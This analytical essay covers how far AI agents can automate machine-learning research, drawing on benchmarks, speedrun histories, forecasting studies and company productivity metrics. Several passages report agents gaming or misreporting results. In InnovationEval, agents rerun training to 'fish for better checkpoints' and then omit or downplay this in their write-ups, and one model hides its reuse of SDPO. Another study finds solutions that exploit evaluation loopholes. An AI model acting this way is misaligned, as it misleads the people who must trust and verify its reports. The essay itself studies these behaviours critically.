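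A separate language model sorted the code changes in 280 submissions into eight kinds. Four affect only how the run is carried out: its length and how often it saves, the hyperparameters, which saved model to keep, and how many weights to train. The other four affect how the model learns: the loss, the source of supervision, the update rule, and the training data.

Seventeen submissions had no change to classify. Of the remaining 263, 141 did not change the learning procedure and averaged 0.126, barely above the shipped algorithm. The 122 that changed it averaged 0.226, and the most common change was to the loss (87 submissions).

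Even the count of 122 algorithmic changes may be too high, because it includes at most 21 submissions that altered the training data. Chi and colleagues say elsewhere that selecting or generating data differs from improving how a model learns.

### Whether algorithmic changes cause the higher scores

The gap of 0.100 between the two averages is about 4.5 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to luck. But the agents chose whether to change the learning procedure, and the stronger ones did so more often. Those agents might have scored higher anyway, if only because their code had fewer bugs. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not randomised, but add that the same ordering holds within four of the five models they classified, so differences between models cannot be the whole explanation.

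One task, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, also has a large influence on the averages. The shipped reinforcement-learning code trained a model that solved 17% of the boards, and eight configurations raised this to 88% or more. Without Sokoban, the two averages are 0.182 and 0.128, so the gap shrinks by almost half. If those eight attempts had only matched the shipped algorithm, the whole benchmark's mean would have been about 0.142 instead of 0.166.

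Reasoning effort is a better test than the choice of model because the researchers set it. The table shows the share of submissions that changed how the model learns and the mean scores calculated from the published results. Only the three GPT-5.6 models had the lowest setting, so the last column shows them separately.

| Reasoning effort | Changed how the model learns | Mean score, all models | Mean score, GPT-5.6 models |
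|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 0.094 | 0.094 |
| Low | 39% | 0.151 | 0.129 |
| Medium | 33% | 0.160 | 0.134 |
| High | 49% | 0.195 | 0.161 |
| Very high | 65% | 0.163 | 0.162 |
| Maximum | 64% | 0.196 | 0.204 |

Chi and colleagues conclude that extra effort helps mainly by making agents willing to attempt algorithmic changes, not by making the attempts better. The figures only partly support this. If changing the learning procedure itself added 0.100 to a score, raising the share of such submissions from 8% to 64% would add 0.056 to the mean, about half of the observed rise of 0.102. Some of the rest comes from agents completing the task more often, since 12 of the 19 attempts that scored zero were at the two lowest effort settings.

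The mean fell from high to very high effort, even though more submissions changed the learning procedure. There is so little data that one task, Sokoban, accounts for the entire drop. Claude Opus 5 solved every Sokoban board at low, medium and high effort, but only 21% and 23% of them at the two highest settings.

The cause is much clearer in individual cases. The original Sokoban code had the same hardware and training time as the submissions that solved every board, and a different learning rate seems unlikely to have closed that gap. But on the programming task, no change helped much, and the best of 29 attempts raised the share of correct answers only from 12.7% to 13.8%. So algorithmic changes probably cause higher scores where the original method is far from the best known one, but 0.100 is not a reliable estimate of their effect. An experiment could settle the matter by letting a random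 half of the agents change only hyperparameters and the rest change anything.

### Known methods in new places

The agents that solved every Sokoban board replaced reinforcement learning with imitation learning. They generated puzzles, used a program to label each position with its best move, and trained the model on those labels. This changes how the model learns, but imitation learning is an old method. It works here because a program can solve the puzzles, and it would not help on a task for which nobody has a solver.

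The pruning task had a similar result. The repository's code removes weights in one pass and does no training afterwards. One agent used a different rule to choose which weights to keep, then trained the pruned model to imitate the original. Together, these changes reduced perplexity from 53.4 to about 13. When an intermediate attempt gave a perplexity of 572, the agent traced the problem to a bug that overwrote the first layer's input, and fixed it. This was competent research engineering, but every component was already known, and Chi and colleagues write that the agents "recover a competent default rather than design past one".

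Studies that measure novelty directly also find little of it. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined 252 solutions, each the best of three that a model produced for a task. At most three counted as novel. In 111, the agent had stacked several established techniques on a standard approach. In 16, it had exploited a loophole in the evaluation, and GPT-5.5 produced half of those.

Such counts depend on how novelty is judged. *When AI Designs AI* (2026) warns that a language model acting as the judge can be biased and inconsistent, and instead analyses the design of agents' methods module by module. Language models draft the list of possible modules from human methods, and human experts review it until they accept it. Because the list comes from human methods, it may not describe very unusual ideas well.

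In *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026) studied two agent systems on ten tasks from Kaggle competitions. They measured how much each solution differed from the agent's own earlier attempts and from people's submissions. The agents found unfamiliar kinds of solution, but these did not score better.

Recombining known methods may be enough for some purposes. In *Athanor*, Zhang, Ling and Wei (2026) had agents use public data to train a small raw language model to reason, and judged that current agents can do this. The agents succeeded with standard fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, averaging one another's models, and repeatedly training a model on its own outputs. One agent also changed how the model generates its practice answers, and others adopted the change.

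*MLS-Bench* (2026) is designed to exclude gains that come only from engineering. Each of its 140 tasks asks for a better version of one component, such as an optimiser or a loss, and the improvement must also work in settings other than the one where the agent found it. The results showed a large gap between agents' engineering ability and their ability to discover methods. Chi and colleagues object that the scores still combine gains from better execution with gains from better learning rules, and that telling the agent which component to change does part of the researcher's work.

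### How much human progress agents recover

In May 2026, the company Intology compared agents with the history of the nanoGPT speedrun. In *NanoGPT-Bench*, the agents Codex, Claude Code and autoresearch recovered only 9.3% of the progress that human contestants had made. They spent most of their computation on hyperparameter tuning. Claude Code and autoresearch considered algorithmic changes more often than Codex, but usually did not implement them.

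*Automating ML for Science* describes a similar drift towards tuning. Its agents started a run with varied ideas but gradually narrowed their search to exhaustive hyperparameter sweeps and combinations of existing models.

The 9.3% seems to conflict with Prime Intellect's August result, in which Claude Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap to the human record without inventing a fundamentally new method. Newer models explain part of the difference. GPT-5.5, which was current in May, did far worse than Fable in August, though its run was much shorter.

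The percentages also depend heavily on the chosen start and end points. Fable's program would have closed about 188% of the gap if measured against May's human record of 2,990 steps instead of August's 2,600. An agent's percentage can therefore fall because the human record improved, and figures from contests with different rules and starting points are not directly comparable. Prime Intellect has no strong conviction that methods from the speedrun would be useful for training real models.

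### Matching a paper the agents had not seen

A more direct test of invention is to ask an agent for a method as good as one that researchers have just published, before any model has learned about it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, did this in InnovationEval. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, summarise the results. The target was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a language model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and neither had seen the paper. They had to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing baseline. Their success can be expressed as

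share of the gain = (agent's score − baseline score) / (SDPO's score − baseline score)

On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the gain. But its method made training much slower, and someone using the baseline could have spent the extra time on more training. When Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of time, the share fell to 15%. Even that gain appears to come from earlier methods that the model had learned before the test. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance at all.

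Both agents nevertheless reported better results than they had achieved. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best scores. This selection inflates scores, as it does for the winner of any search, and the transcripts show that both agents recognised this. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described the new mechanisms in detail, although these contributed little, and barely acknowledged the existing work behind them. Epoch's researchers had to check every result themselves, so such an agent saves less labour.

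By the time Epoch finished its report, newer models had appeared whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Testing them could no longer show whether they would have invented the method, only whether knowing it was enough to match the original result. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO. It did not mention the technique in its account of its work, although it had searched the code for the technique's name. Claude Fable 5.1 started implementing SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments, much as weaker agents on the speedrun had abandoned good ideas too early. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result.

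Owen and Bye infer that carrying out ideas is a bottleneck, as well as coming up with them. The shortfall may also have arisen because the SDPO paper left out details needed to reproduce its results, as papers often do and as Li and Talwalkar found in architecture search. If so, a human team working from the text might also have fallen short.

The test also has no human control group. Epoch compared the agents with one successful project, and a different team with the same starting code and 3,000 GPU-hours might well have found nothing as good. InnovationEval therefore shows that these two agents could not reliably produce a publishable advance on demand, but it does not show how they compare with a typical researcher. Because the test used only one target paper, it also cannot show whether SDPO is unusually hard to match.

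### Predicting which ideas will work

Agents may prefer tuning partly because they can't tell in advance which larger changes are worth a long training run. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of judgement in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* They had language models propose 288 changes to programs for eight Kaggle tasks, half meant to improve the score and half to worsen it, and tested every change. Five models then predicted the effect of each change from the code. Excluding failed runs and unusable predictions left 269 changes.

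Claude Opus 5.5 was the best forecaster. It predicted the direction of 82% of the changes correctly, and its predictions shared about half their variance with the outcomes (R² = 0.49). Under a simple statistical model, choosing such a forecaster's top-ranked idea yields on average √0.49, or 70%, of the gain from the best idea available. For Kimi K3, the weakest forecaster, the figure was 36%. The models' forecasts were not biased towards their own ideas.

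All five underestimated the largest effects. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2. Any forecaster with incomplete information should make predictions less extreme than the outcomes, so this gap alone is not evidence of the systematic underestimation that Bansal and colleagues describe. If a forecaster's predictions are right on average, the slope of predictions against outcomes equals R². For Opus 5.5, the slope was 0.61 and R² was 0.49, so when it predicts an improvement of one standard deviation, the actual improvement averages about 0.49/0.61, or 0.8 standard deviations. By this measure, it is slightly overconfident about large changes.

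This judgement is good enough to avoid many useless runs, but it can't replace running the experiments. The changes, such as adding a second model and averaging the predictions, were also typical of competition entries. Forecasting the effect of a new loss function on a large language model may be harder.

### Larger budgets and newer models

Short budgets might explain why agents stay with safe changes, because four hours on one GPU leave little time for an idea that fails several times before it works. However, agents in InnovationEval had about 750 times as many GPU-hours as an agent has for exploration in AI4AI-Bench, and they did not invent anything comparable to SDPO either. OpenRSI, an open research project, is preparing larger tasks that use up to 20,864 H100-hours per run.

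The repositories in AI4AI-Bench are public, and a model may have been trained on later papers that improved on them. This contamination would raise an agent's score, so it cannot explain the low averages, but a high score might come from reproducing a published method rather than inventing one. InnovationEval avoided the problem for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol by using a paper newer than their training data. This protection lasted only months, and testing the next generation of models requires a new paper.

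Models have also improved. In METR's November capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Owen and Bye say recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

Radar Digital's *FrontierML* describes the most recent test, a November 2026 benchmark from the startup Synthetic Sciences. Five models, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, attempted 25 open problems in machine learning, such as how to pretrain a language model without backpropagation. The agents had 12 hours with H100 GPUs and a library of papers and data, but they could not see the scoring criteria, so they had to work out how to measure progress themselves. Fable 5.2 did best, averaging 0.523 on the benchmark's own scale, which is not comparable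 with AI4AI-Bench's. No model reached Synthetic Sciences' threshold for high performance on any problem.

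## Judging how far search automates machine-learning research

The share of machine-learning research that agents could take over depends on what the research consists of and what agents can do. The nanoGPT speedrun provides an unusually complete record of such research because contestants publish the code behind every improvement.

### What 77 speedrun records consisted of

In the speedrun's main track, contestants may also change the architecture and the low-level code, and they compete on training time on eight H100 GPUs instead of the number of steps. From May 2024 to March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speed-up. In April 2026, METR classified each record, with help from Claude Code, by how non-obvious its idea was:

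| Rating | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow | Using a library or tuning hyperparameters | Lowering a cap on the model's raw output scores from 30 to 15 |
| Moderate | Adapting a technique in a way that takes expertise | Raising the batch size in three phases |
| Deep | A novel idea, or an unexpected use of one from another field | Feeding hashed pairs of tokens into every layer |
| Breakthrough | New research that others adopt widely | The Muon optimiser |

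Shallow and moderate ideas together made training about 21 times as fast. To turn this into a share of the total, we need to know how the factors combine. METR also divided the speed-up by the origin of the ideas: 6.7-fold from techniques that contestants imported directly, 3.0-fold from ones they adapted and 1.6-fold from ones they invented. These three numbers multiply to 32 but add up to only 11.3, so the factors multiply. Deep and breakthrough ideas therefore contributed a factor of 31/21, or about 1.5. On a logarithmic scale, which counts every halving of the training time equally, the share of shallow and moderate ideas is

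ln 21 / ln 31 ≈ 0.89

However, a numerical search could not have found the full 89% of the progress, because METR's shallow category includes adopting new software, such as FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool that gave a 30% speed-up. Many moderate ideas also needed new code.

In a later study, METR had a language model estimate the hours behind each record, and an invented change took about eight times as much effort per 1% of speed-up as an imported one. By that ratio, contestants spent about twice as much effort on invented ideas as on imported ones, for a quarter of the speed-up on the logarithmic scale, so easy ideas did not take 89% of the work. METR calls the estimates of hours very speculative, and they leave out the work of the researchers who first developed the imported techniques.

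Only one of the first 20 records, the one that introduced Muon, rested on an invented idea, because contestants were still catching up with published research. Among later records, the share rose to a third. An agent that joined the contest now would therefore find fewer easy gains than the 89% implies.

METR adds that the history contains only successes, so it doesn't show how many ideas people or agents tried without success. Pretraining a small model is also only one part of AI research. METR found agents' contributions to four of the records relatively shallow, but randomly chosen human records from the same period look much the same, so this is not good evidence that agents have shallower ideas. One agent discovered that compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months, which the human contestants had missed.

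### What a budget buys from an agent and from a person

METR made a more direct comparison in July 2026. It gave six language models up to $10,000 each for computation and model fees, and started them from record 78, which trained in about 86 seconds. Two leading contestants described how long their own improvements had taken. From this, METR estimated that a person needs about 16 hours, or $2,500 of labour, for each further 1% speed-up.

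METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the person only at smaller budgets. The horizon was about $3,300 for Claude Opus 4.8, which made training 1.5% faster, and $2,300 for GPT-5.5, which made it 1% faster. At METR's rate, a person with $10,000 would gain about 4%. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR reran the programs.

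The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He rejected tricks that depended on the exact target loss, such as freezing part of the model once the loss was within 0.001 of the target. He described most of the changes as "fiddling with knobs", but praised GPT-5.5 for rewriting the data-loading code.

The horizon depends heavily on how much human progress costs. Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120 if 1% costs a person $1,000 instead of $2,500, and rises to $14,400 if 1% costs $10,000. Newer models would probably do better, since Claude Fable 5 was far ahead of both in Prime Intellect's August tests on another track.

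### Improvements that appear only at scale

The speedrun fixes the size of the model, so it cannot reveal methods whose advantage grows with size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) attributes most of the progress it could reconstruct to such methods. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations on small models, they could account for a factor of less than 10.

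They then trained LSTMs, the leading language-model design before the transformer, and transformers at several sizes. They measured the gain f(C), defined so that the new method matches the old one while using C/f(C) of computation instead of C. Suppose that the loss, minus the part no model can remove, is aC^(−α) for the old method and bC^(−β) for the new one. Setting the two losses equal gives

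f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

If the exponents α and β are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If β is larger, the gain grows with computation. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach one level of loss and about a twenty-ninth to reach a lower one. Extending the curves to the large models of 2023 gives these gains:

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share on a logarithmic scale |
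|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6-fold | 12% |

A search that uses short runs may reject a method of this kind. Suppose a new architecture needs as much computation as the old one at 10¹⁹ operations, and its gain grows as C^0.2. At 10¹⁷ operations, roughly the size of a ten-minute run in the Auto-Research Arena, it would need 2.5 times as much computation as the old architecture, so an agent would discard it. At 10²² operations, it would need only a quarter as much.

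The second row of the table is a historical case. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more training text. Hoffmann and colleagues replaced it in 2022 with a rule that gives the text a larger share. The rules are about equally efficient at the scales Kaplan's team tested, but their efficiency differs at larger scales. Later researchers attributed the error in Kaplan's rule partly to the small models used in the experiments.

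The 352-fold figure comes from a very long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues trained models of at most 29 million parameters, and their fitted curves start at about a millionth of the computation used for the 2023 models. Their total of 3,360-fold leaves a factor of 6.5 in Ho's estimate unexplained. They also acknowledge that thorough hyperparameter searches at every model size might improve how LSTMs scale, which would shrink the transformer's advantage.

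*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a later analysis by a member of the same team, found no speedrun technique that is clearly like the transformer in this respect. The speedrun's gains are similar at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, though slightly larger in the smaller model. The speedrun's founder has said that some of the techniques are unlikely to scale. The 89% share of shallow and moderate ideas therefore describes progress at a fixed small size, and probably overstates their share in the history of large models.

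Researchers can look for scale-dependent methods by testing each candidate at several sizes and comparing slopes, much as they do to predict learning rates. But each candidate then needs more computation, and the slope is hard to measure if the sizes are close together.

### Decisions that people still make

Before and after any automated search, somebody has to decide what is worth searching for and whether to believe the result. Agents have taken over some of these decisions but not others:

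| Decision | What people still do | What agents do |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Set priorities and choose problems | Propose the next experiment within a project |
| The objective | Write the score and its limits | Improve a given score, and occasionally devise one |
| The search space | Choose the starting program and what may change | Edit anything they have permission to change |
| Rules against gaming | Fix seeds, hide test data and reject brittle tricks | Review code for errors |
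| Reading the results | Decide which findings to trust and pursue | Diagnose failures, estimate noise and write summaries |
| When to stop | Set budgets, and decide whether to scale up or halt | End single runs and lines of work, sometimes too early |

Automation has changed the search space most, because agents can edit the code themselves. It has changed the choice of research question least. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), a report on its own researchers, found that high-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of what its coding agents wrote. People set the priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

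Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports a test that shows how much agents can do once people have chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The problem was whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. A team of Claude agents designed every experiment and closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computation. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

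Choosing the next step from results is a harder skill to measure. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions at which the researcher had taken an unproductive detour. It showed Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion 64% of the time for Mythos Preview, the best model in April 2026, and 51% of the time for the best model in November 2025.

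These moments favour the model because Anthropic selected them for the researcher's mistakes. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If both kinds of moment were equally common, the judge would prefer them about 42% of the time. The rise over five months is therefore better evidence than the 64%.

Anthropic argues that weak judgement need not hold progress back much, because ideas like the transformer arrive years apart. It says most progress in between comes from scaling things up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. But Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the change to transformers alone produced 72% of the gains they could reconstruct. The two views are partly compatible, because the transformer's advantage became large only after years of incremental work on bigger models.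 They differ on how much an organisation loses if its agents can do everything except recognise the next idea like the transformer.

### Activity and output at AI companies

The companies that use research agents most heavily have begun to publish measurements. In its September report, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) points out that OpenAI used its own metrics to judge this. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

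OpenAI also reported that by mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so four agents that pursue the same bad idea for eight hours add four agent-workdays and perhaps no progress. Spending doesn't measure progress either. The median researcher used more than $600 of model output a day at public prices, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports bills of up to $23,000 a day for the heaviest users.

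The table sets several measurements side by side. Its last column separates activity, which can grow without producing anything useful, from results.

| Company | Measurement | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agent running time per human workday, August 2026 | 3.1 workdays | Activity |
| OpenAI | Experiments per researcher running them, August 2026 | Highest since January 2025 | Activity |
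| Anthropic | Code merged per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times the 2024 level | Activity |
| Anthropic | Output compared with working without AI, March 2026 | 4 times (median estimate) | Staff opinion |
| Anthropic | Speed-up of a small training program, April 2026 | 52-fold, up from 3-fold in May 2025 | Results on a fixed test |

Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The 52-fold speed-up is a useful measure, and a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold on the same test. But Anthropic warns that the figure depends on how inefficient the starting program was and is not a real-world training speed-up. METR's agents started from a program that people had already optimised for two years, and gained only 1% to 1.5%.

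OpenAI published a follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). It counts lines of code and experiments as outputs, alongside an index of model capability. Only the index measures what the research is meant to improve, but it also reflects growth in OpenAI's computing power.

The same follow-up estimates how often agents finish research tasks without help, which is more informative than running time. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks writing the code that runs finished models for users, so an organisation that automates the monitoring could still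 need people to write that code.

Surveys of staff are hard to interpret because a person can work much faster without producing much more of value. METR (2026) therefore asks separately about speed (the difference in how long tasks take) and value (what a researcher's team or leadership would find worthwhile). People also misjudge their own speed. Programmers in an early-2025 experiment cited by Kwa (2026) thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey offered little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR added that the report had overlooked the possibility that AI research could accelerate substantially before it is fully automated.

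Outside checks are also difficult. The evaluators for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had extensive access to Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

### From faster steps to faster research

Even an accurate measure of how much faster one activity has become doesn't give the speed-up of research as a whole. Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, gives the total when the other work stays the same. If a share p of the time becomes g times as fast, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

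1 / ((1 − p) + p/g)

If automated search speeds up the work that takes up 40% of research time tenfold, the total time falls to 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64 of the original, so research becomes about 1.56 times as fast. Even if that work took no time, research would be only 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times as fast. Anthropic has already met this kind of limit, when its staff produced more code with Claude and human review became a bottleneck.

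Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs the same mix of work as before. But when tuning becomes cheap, a researcher can tune more and, for example, spend less time working out good settings by theory. Kwa uses a standard economic formula that allows for this:

U = (pg^(σ−1) + 1 − p)^(1/(σ−1))

Here U is the increase in a researcher's output, and σ measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other. With σ = 0, the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. As σ approaches 1, it becomes g^p. For the example of 40% of the time and a tenfold speed-up, it gives:

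| Ease of replacement (σ) | Increase in output | Limit if the faster work took no time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl's law) | 1.56-fold | 1.67-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.89-fold | 2.78-fold |
| 1 | 2.51-fold | None |

Kwa applied this formula to Anthropic's eightfold rise in code, assuming that researchers used to spend half their time coding. If the new code is comparable to the old, some replacement must be possible, because with σ = 0 code output could at most have doubled. With σ between 0.5 and 2, the rise implies that each researcher produces about 2.8 times as much as before.

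However, the new code may not be comparable. METR's earlier experiment gives a rough figure of 1.83 times as many lines for AI-written code with the same function. If that is right, Kwa's estimate falls to about 2. It would fall further if much of the code is barely useful, such as elaborate tools that nobody would have written by hand. Kwa settles on about 2.5, and notes that others at METR disagree with the assumptions and conclusion.

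The pace of research rises less than the output of each researcher, because research also depends on computing power. Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of research = (researcher output)^0.55 × (computation)^0.45

If computation stays the same, a 2.83-fold rise in researcher output makes research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the speed requires a 3.52-fold rise. The eightfold rise in code can therefore be consistent with Anthropic's April statement that AI had left its overall pace "well short of" a sustained doubling.

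### Whether computation for experiments limits further acceleration

If agents make researchers' work very cheap, experiments may become the main constraint, since a training run needs the same computation whoever designed it. In METR's speedrun tests, experiments accounted for about 70% to 90% of most agents' costs. OpenAI also says that computation may become a more important limit as others disappear. In August, it restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the affected experiments' use of computation fell by 59% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed computation, as we would expect if researchers had more experiments than they had the computation to run.

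Scale-dependent methods strengthen the argument. Gundlach and colleagues write that limits on computation would make it harder both to benefit from such methods and to discover them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the first problem with an extreme model, in which capability is

C = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computation for training. If both start at 100, capability is 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing until T also grows. Once T reaches 1,000, capability is 1,000,000, ten times what the old algorithms would have given. Under this model, a sudden improvement in algorithms pays off only as fast as developers can build data centres.

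The same paper suggests another explanation, that researchers may have found algorithms that favour large scale because computation was growing and they were looking for ways to use it. If computation became scarce, they might look for methods that work well at small scale, and past progress would be a poor guide to how many such methods exist.

Some evidence also suggests that ideas limit progress more than computing power does, at least in small-scale work. The two speedrun contestants METR interviewed had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computation for all their records, and one said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." METR's agents ran many experiments inefficiently, but METR doubts that running them more efficiently would have improved the agents' best results. Better search also gets more from the same machines, as Hyperband did by stopping weak trials early. However, experiments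 on small models are unusually cheap, so contestants would notice a shortage of ideas sooner than a company that trains large models.

Kwa adds that computation is tripling every year, which by Greenblatt's formula would make research about 1.6 times as fast each year even if researchers became no more productive. A company that is short of computation today may therefore still speed up its research, although part of the speedup would come from spending rather than automation.

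The disagreement depends largely on how far researchers' work can replace experiments. Greenblatt's formula assumes it can replace many of them, so a tenfold rise in researcher output with fixed computation makes research 3.5 times as fast, and further rises can speed it up without limit. With the same starting weights but an elasticity of substitution between labour and computation of 0.5, the same rise makes research only twice as fast, and no amount of extra labour can make it more than 2.2 times as fast. Kwa's analysis of Anthropic's code cannot show which elasticity is right, because it concerns how coding replaces other human work, not how labour replaces computation.
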